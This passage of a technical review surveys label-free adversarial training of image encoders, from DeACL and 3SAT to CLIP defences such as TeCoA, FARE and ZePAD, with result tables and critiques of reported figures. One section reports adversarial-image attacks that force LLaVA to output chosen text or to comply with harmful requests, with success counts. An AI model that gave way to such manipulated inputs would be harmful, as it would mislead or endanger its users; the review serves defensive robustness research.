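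ProFeAT's lead over TRADES may come partly from other parts of its training setup. Its student starts from a SimCLR encoder, and its images go through AutoAugment, a set of strong transformations. The comparison would be fairer if TRADES had both. Zhang, Tang and Cao also object that a method using AutoAugment is not entirely free of labels, because AutoAugment's designers searched for the transformations that gave the best accuracy on labelled images.

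The student's features also transferred well from CIFAR-10 to STL-10. With probes fitted for STL-10 on the large networks, accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.65% for ProFeAT, 30.49% for TRADES and 28.43% for DeACL.

### Overfitting to the training images

Zhang, Tang and Cao investigated whether DeACL's remaining weakness was in how well its robustness carries over from training images to new ones. In their run with a ResNet-34, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.59% for training images and 56.55% for test images, and on CIFAR-100 it was 52.98% and 30.68%. Supervised adversarial training has the same problem, so they borrowed two remedies used there.

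One technique is to make the training data more varied with TrivialAugment, which picks a transformation and its strength at random and so doesn't need a search that uses labels. Teacher and student both receive the transformed images. The student keeps separate normalisation statistics for each of the four combinations of mild or strong transformation and clean or attacked image. The finished network uses the statistics for mildly transformed, attacked images.

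The other remedy perturbs the weights as well as the images. Before each update, the algorithm moves the student's weights a small distance in the direction that increases the loss. Training the student to do well with these altered weights favours solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect. Perturbing the weights from the start disturbed the learning of clean features, so this step begins only after 60 epochs.

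| Network and dataset | DeACL, clean | DeACL, AutoAttack | With both remedies, clean | With both remedies, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.17% | 45.31% | 81.76% | 45.12% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 82.46% | 47.99% | 84.57% | 49.22% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 83.32% | 48.24% | 85.22% | 49.49% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 51.44% | 21.31% | 53.54% | 23.42% |

The small network gained only clean accuracy, and Zhang, Tang and Cao suspect that it lacks the capacity for such varied data. On the ResNet-34, the gap between training and test images narrowed from 19.0 to 16.8 points on CIFAR-10 and from 22.3 to 17.6 on CIFAR-100, so most of the gap remains. Zhang, Tang and Cao compare their method only with other label-free ones. The ResNet-34's result on CIFAR-10 falls between those of the two networks that Addepalli and colleagues trained with TRADES, 47.60% and 51.59%. By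 this rough comparison, the method performs about as well as supervised training.

### A claim to have overtaken supervised training

*3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) combines BYOL with an attack, as BYORL does, but uses a separate loss for each. The BYOL loss compares clean random views, and the second loss compares the original photograph, without cropping or recolouring, with its attacked copy. 3SAT needs one attack per image, while ACL and DynACL need two. Training took 14.28 hours, about half as long as DynACL.

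An image and its attacked copy are so alike that the second loss is small from the beginning, and training on both losses at full weight collapsed. 3SAT therefore phases the second one in. Its weight at epoch *t* is

$$s(t) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{t-W}{K-W}\right)$$

where *K* is the total number of epochs and *W* the length of a warm-up without attacks. With 1,000 epochs and a warm-up of 200, the weight is 0.5 at epoch 600. On CIFAR-100 this warm-up raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.96% to 28.04%. CIFAR-10 needed none.

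Fang and colleagues compare 3SAT with the best supervised ResNet-18 they found on RobustBench, which had learned from additional synthetic images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 84.59% | 55.54% |
| 3SAT, standard linear probe | 89.14% | 49.73% |
| 3SAT, adversarial linear probe | 88.23% | 54.81% |
| 3SAT, adversarial full fine-tuning | 93.55% | 66.79% |

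They conclude that self-supervised adversarial training has surpassed supervised training by 11.25 points. That figure comes from the last row, where supervised adversarial training updated every weight using all the CIFAR-10 labels. It shows at most that 3SAT is a good starting point for supervised training. With the encoder frozen and a standard probe, 3SAT is 5.8 points behind the supervised network under attack, though 4.6 points ahead on clean images.

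The last row is also hard to believe. A ResNet-18 that Kim and colleagues trained ordinarily reached 92.82% clean accuracy but had no robustness. 3SAT would beat it on clean images and still withstand two thirds of AutoAttack's attempts, after 25 epochs of fine-tuning. The other label-free encoders in the same comparison reached at most 50.60% this way. Some entries in the comparison are wrong. It lists RoCL's accuracy with an adversarial probe as 8.72%, which is its CIFAR-100 result with a standard probe. Luo and colleagues had measured 29.69%. Fang and colleagues have published their code, so an independent group could repeat the fine-tuning and the attack.

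## Label-free adversarial training of large pretrained encoders

The methods so far train an encoder on a small collection of photographs and test it on one or two classification tasks. A large public encoder may serve hundreds of systems that sort pictures, search them or answer questions about them. Whoever makes such an encoder robust doesn't know these tasks and can't compute a loss for them. The existing systems also depend on the encoder's current features, and may stop working until they are retrained if the features of clean images change. A robust replacement therefore has to resist attacks and still give clean images nearly the same features as before. Attackers don't need to know the task either. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this by altering images so that their features match those of a picture the attacker chose.

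### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

Most of this research uses CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP can be used for zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without further training. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the class whose caption vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Many vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, combine CLIP's frozen image encoder with a language model and a small part that connects the two.

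The first method for making CLIP robust, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), comes from Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. Write φ(*x*) for the vector of an image, ψ(*t*ₖ) for the vector of the caption for class *k*, and *f*ₖ(*x*) for the cosine similarity between them. For training images *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, TeCoA solves

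$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_{y_i}(z)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(z)}}$$

This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues, with caption vectors as the weights of a frozen last layer. PGD changes the image so that its embedding moves away from the caption of its true class and toward the captions of other classes, and the weight update moves the embedding back. Both steps therefore use the label. With 1,000 classes and cosines between −1 and 1, the loss as written cannot fall below about 4.9, so implementations presumably divide the cosines by a small temperature, as SimCLR does.

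According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training ruins zero-shot classification because it breaks the match between images and text, and TeCoA's main contribution was to include that match in the loss. Mao and colleagues trained with TeCoA for 10 epochs, using two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255, and report an average gain in robust accuracy of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains a small set of added inputs instead of the encoder's weights. It worked better than fine-tuning when the loss used no text, and worse when it did.

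Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) removed both the labels and the text in *Robust CLIP*. Their method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), compares the attacked image with the output of the original encoder, φ_Org, on the clean image:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

The frozen target plays the same role as the teacher's vector in DeACL, but FARE has one loss term where DeACL has two. That term is enough to protect clean images too, because the clean image is in the box. If the maximum squared distance for an image is 4, then no image in the box, including the clean one, has features more than 2 away from the original vector. As with the consistency losses described earlier, the first attacks cannot start exactly at the clean image.

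For a fair comparison, Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet, though FARE ignored the labels. They fine-tuned ViT-L/14, a large transformer version of CLIP, for two epochs, using ten PGD steps of 1/255 and a budget of either 2/255 or 4/255. Each epoch required eleven gradient computations for each of 1.28 million images, or about 28 million in total over both epochs. CLIP's original training required 12.8 billion, one for each of 400 million pairs in each of 32 epochs, so the fine-tuning adds about 0.2%.

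### Results on zero-shot classification

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over 13 other datasets. Neither method trained on images from those 13. The attacks are the two forms of APGD from AutoAttack, with 100 steps each, on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
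|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Because it learned from ImageNet's labels, TeCoA is far more accurate than FARE under attack on ImageNet, and at the smaller training budget it even beats the original CLIP on clean images. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is about 7 points higher than TeCoA's at either training budget. Their robustness there is similar, except when the attack exceeds the training budget. When encoders trained at 2/255 were attacked at 4/255, accuracy was 20.5% for FARE and 27.0% for TeCoA.

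FARE's half-point lead in the last column is an artefact of one dataset, PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. The two encoders trained at 4/255 each classify 50.0% of its clean images correctly, the same as guessing. Under attack at 4/255, FARE still classifies 50.2% correctly and TeCoA 44.0%. An encoder that puts nearly every image in the same class would look perfectly robust on this test. Without PCAM, both averages are about 31%.

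These budgets are smaller than the 8/255 usual on CIFAR-10. Results at different budgets are generally not comparable, but a larger budget can only help the attacker. FARE trained at 4/255 has 34.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, so its accuracy at 8/255 would be no higher, while DynACL++ reached 46.46% at 8/255 with a much smaller network. FARE is therefore less robust on CIFAR-10 than DynACL++, which was trained on CIFAR-10 images. This is expected, since FARE was not trained on them and had no linear classifier fitted to its features.

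Schlarmann and colleagues also checked that their settings did not put TeCoA at a disadvantage. The next table shows results for ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP, with a training budget of 1/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 1/255 | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 1/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.2% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA as released by Mao and colleagues | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% | 9.8% |
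| TeCoA with the new settings | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% | 9.6% |
| FARE | 62.1% | 32.9% | 60.5% | 38.0% | 2.9% |

The new settings improved TeCoA by more than 15 points on ImageNet, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) used them for its TeCoA baseline. As before, FARE keeps most of the clean accuracy but loses robustness faster than TeCoA when attacks exceed the training budget.

Schlarmann and colleagues chose a learning rate that favoured FARE's strengths. In trials with ViT-B/32 and a training budget of 4/255, raising the learning rate tenfold increased FARE's ImageNet accuracy at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2% but lowered clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. They kept the lower rate to protect zero-shot accuracy, which they measured on the same 13 datasets they later used for the comparison. Measuring that accuracy requires labels, so the choice of learning rate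 depended on labels even though FARE's loss does not use them.

### What FARE keeps and what it inherits

TeCoA's loss contains only the captions of ImageNet's classes, so training can change CLIP features that matter for other captions without affecting the loss. For example, ImageNet's classes do not distinguish makes of car. On Stanford Cars, whose classes do, clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA and to 70.5% with FARE, both trained at 2/255.

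The second way concerns the length of the vectors. If fine-tuning tripled the length of an image's vector, every cosine would stay the same, so neither TeCoA's loss nor zero-shot classification would be affected. But vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the features at their full length, and their connecting parts were not trained on vectors that long. FARE penalises any change to the vector, including a change in length.

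Schlarmann and colleagues measured feature drift on 500 ImageNet test images as the average squared distance from the original encoder's clean features. The attack budget was 4/255.

| Images | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0 | 236.9 | 32.7 | 292.7 | 47.6 |
| Attacked | 903.8 | 301.9 | 103.9 | 335.0 | 81.9 |

Most of TeCoA's distance from the original encoder's features is present before any attack. The second row measures distance from those original features, so it shows how badly TeCoA fits a system built around the original encoder. It does not show that TeCoA is unstable, because it does not measure distance from TeCoA's own features for the clean image.

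They also proved that small drift preserves zero-shot classification. For any caption *t*,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2}$$

The proof has two steps. First, a cosine is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so it changes by at most the distance between the two scaled image vectors. Second, that distance is at most the distance between the unscaled vectors plus the difference in their lengths, all divided by the length of the original vector. The difference in lengths is no larger than the distance between the unscaled vectors, hence the factor of 2. If the original vector has length 20 and the new one lies within 1 of it, no cosine changes by more than 0.1, so a class whose cosine led all others by more than 0.2 keeps its lead, whatever the captions are.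 The same steps work with an attacked image *z* in place of *x* in the new encoder, so a low FARE loss also limits how much an attack can change the cosines. As with feature displacement, this limit holds only for the true maximum of the loss over allowed attacks, which PGD may not find.

FARE can preserve only what the original encoder has, so the original's mistakes and fragile features cause the same problems as those of DeACL's teacher.

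The loss also controls drift only on images like those in the training set. Training with FARE at 2/255 lowered clean accuracy by less than a point on ImageNet, but on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4%, slightly below TeCoA's 26.1%. Since FARE needs no labels, an obvious remedy would be to add unlabelled satellite images to its training set.

Finally, although FARE's fine-tuning uses no labels, it starts from CLIP, which was trained on captions that people wrote. Those captions contain far more information about a picture's content than SimCLR can learn from two crops. FARE's results therefore do not show what is possible without human descriptions.

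### Captions and questions under attack

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining anything else. The table shows LLaVA's results for describing photographs (COCO) and answering questions about them (VQAv2). The captioning score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The results under attack come from 500 images per task.

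| Image encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

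With LLaVA, FARE does better than TeCoA on every clean test and in captioning under attack, but neither method is clearly ahead in question answering under attack. FARE's advantage is larger than in zero-shot classification, which fits the argument about vector length, since LLaVA uses the unscaled features.

The attack raises the language model's loss on the correct captions or answers, so testing requires labels even though FARE training does not. The attack must also be strong. Schlarmann and colleagues began with attacks that needed little compute and ran at low numerical precision, then used slower, high-precision attacks only on the images where the first ones had failed. For OpenFlamingo with FARE trained at 4/255, an earlier attack left a captioning score of 55.6 at a budget of 4/255. The new attack left 21.7 and took 40 minutes on average, compared with five hours for the earlier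 one. The size of this improvement suggests that an even better attack could lower the scores in the table.

An attacker may also try to make the model output an exact text, such as advice to sell one's stocks. In one test of this on LLaVA, 10,000 steps of APGD at 2/255 succeeded against the original CLIP for all six target texts, on all 25 images used for each. With FARE or TeCoA trained at 4/255, the attack never succeeded, even at 4/255, though zero successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The number of steps mattered here too, because with 500 steps the attack on the original CLIP at 2/255 succeeded only 59.3% of the time.

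Images altered to fool one system can also fool another that uses the same encoder. Images altered at 4/255 to fool OpenFlamingo also lowered LLaVA's captioning score to 25.5, although the two use different language models. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images. A transferred attack like this one is much easier to withstand than a white-box attack.

The robust encoders also partly protected LLaVA against images designed to make it comply with harmful requests. With the original CLIP, an attack at 16/255 got harmful answers to 24 of 40 requests. It got 15 with FARE and 14 with TeCoA, close to the 13 and 14 without any attack. At 64/255, the attack succeeded on 36 requests with the original CLIP and 23 with either robust encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

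Robust encoders still perform worse on clean images. On a test of whether LLaVA reports objects that are absent, the F1 score (higher is better) fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA, both trained at 2/255.

### Between labels and original features

Most later work on CLIP keeps a labelled loss. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes the usual attack as one that raises the cross-entropy for the true label, where each class name is put into a fixed caption template. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds a second term to such a loss to keep the new encoder's class probabilities close to those of the original CLIP. This preserves less of the original encoder's behavior than FARE does, because the probabilities only measure how well an image matches the captions in the training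 set.

Captions of individual images can replace class names, as in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. With a caption such as "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa", the loss can penalise the encoder for losing information about colours, furniture and posture, details that the label "dog" leaves out. Captions can also be machine-generated, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) mentions earlier work in which a generative model writes detailed descriptions of the training images.

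*Finetune Like You Pretrain* also objects that these fine-tuning methods use different data and a different loss from CLIP's pretraining. Its method, AdvFLYP, returns to captioned images from the web and a contrastive loss between attacked images and text. It also matches the original encoder's features and predictions, combining the targets of FARE and the 2024 method. AdvFLYP needs no class labels, but unlike FARE, it depends on text.

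*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces TRAG, which limits feature drift differently for each image, depending on how the original text encoder responds near it. FARE, by contrast, treats drift of a given length the same in every direction. The likely benefit of TRAG is that features can move more freely where doing so would not affect how well they match any caption. That movement might still affect a vision-language model that uses the features directly, as TeCoA's results with LLaVA suggest.

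### Training from the start, and attacks on text

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains a version of CLIP, called ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start, instead of fine-tuning an encoder that has no robustness. It uses web-scale captioned images. The paper reports that short fine-tuning on ImageNet greatly reduces performance on clean images, whereas ΔCLIP keeps CLIP's zero-shot ability and is much more robust, and its robustness carries over to LLaVA. Like CLIP, ΔCLIP needs captions but no class labels.

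The obstacle to adversarially training CLIP from scratch is the amount of computation. With a two-step attack, each training step takes three gradient computations, so repeating all of CLIP's original training this way would take over a thousand times as much computation as FARE. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) had dismissed adversarial training from scratch as impractical for such large models. ΔCLIP shows that it is possible, though few groups would have the computing power to repeat it.

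FARE, TeCoA and ΔCLIP all defend against altered images only. An attacker who can change the text may still be able to break the match between image and text. MMCoA, the method in the 2024 paper, therefore uses two losses. One aligns attacked images with their text, and the other aligns attacked text with its image. The need for the second loss depends on who writes the text. In zero-shot classification, the operator writes the captions and an attacker has no access to them, but in a search engine the text comes from users.

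Masked-image training hides patches of an image and trains the encoder, together with a small decoder, to reconstruct them, so its target requires neither text nor a second network. In an adversarial version, PGD can alter the visible patches to increase the reconstruction error, while the clean pixels remain the target. Because these pixels differ between images, a constant output gives a high error, even without using other images as negatives. But reconstruction depends on fine detail whether or not that detail helps distinguish classes, so robustness in this task may not carry over to classification. In earlier work, adversarial pretraining with Selfie, a related patch-matching task, was less effective than ACL.

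### A defence built from three encoders

In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) present ZePAD, with which they aim to defend all later tasks with one round of tuning and without reducing clean accuracy. ZePAD starts from public self-supervised encoders, but its tuning uses class labels. One part of the loss is cross-entropy between the class predicted for an attacked image and the true label. A second part, which uses no labels, keeps the relative distances between attacked images similar to those between the clean originals.

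ZePAD combines three encoders, each with its own classifier. Two are public encoders that learned by different self-supervised methods and then went through adversarial tuning. The third learns only from clean images of the user's own dataset. If *m* is the highest class probability that a classifier gives, its vote has a weight proportional to

$$c = m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

If the networks' highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are about 70%, 19% and 12%. The idea is that each network is most confident on the kind of image it trained on, so the clean encoder gets the most weight on clean images and the tuned ones get the most on attacked images.

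The main tests use a budget of 10/255 and an attacker who knows the original public encoder's pretraining method and dataset but does not attack the combined system directly. For ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, the table gives averages over eleven pretraining methods. In every row, ZePAD's adversarial tuning used CIFAR-10.

| Later task | Clean, undefended | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, ZePAD |
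|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% | 22.41% | 78.27% |
| STL-10 | 82.63% | 84.86% | 52.03% | 73.19% |
| SVHN | 66.41% | 77.12% | 13.11% | 59.47% |

The averages in the table show no loss of clean accuracy, as the name implies, but this does not hold for every encoder. On CIFAR-10, for instance, clean accuracy fell by 3.8 points for an encoder pretrained with supervised contrastive learning. The gain on SVHN probably has little to do with robustness, since three encoders together can recognise house numbers better than one encoder trained on CIFAR-10.

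The accuracies under attack are not directly comparable with the much lower ones of DynACL++ and ProFeAT. Those two methods faced white-box attacks at 8/255, whereas here the attacker targeted one encoder and the defender used three. In an experiment by Lei and colleagues on a dataset of animal photographs, with an encoder pretrained by DINO, accuracy under attack was 35.46% without a defence and 74.71% with ZePAD. Combining the three encoders without any adversarial tuning gave 59.40%, so the combination alone accounted for about 60% of the total gain. Ordinarily trained encoders have almost no robustness to a white-box attack at this budget, so that part of the gain probably comes from the attacker not knowing the other two networks.
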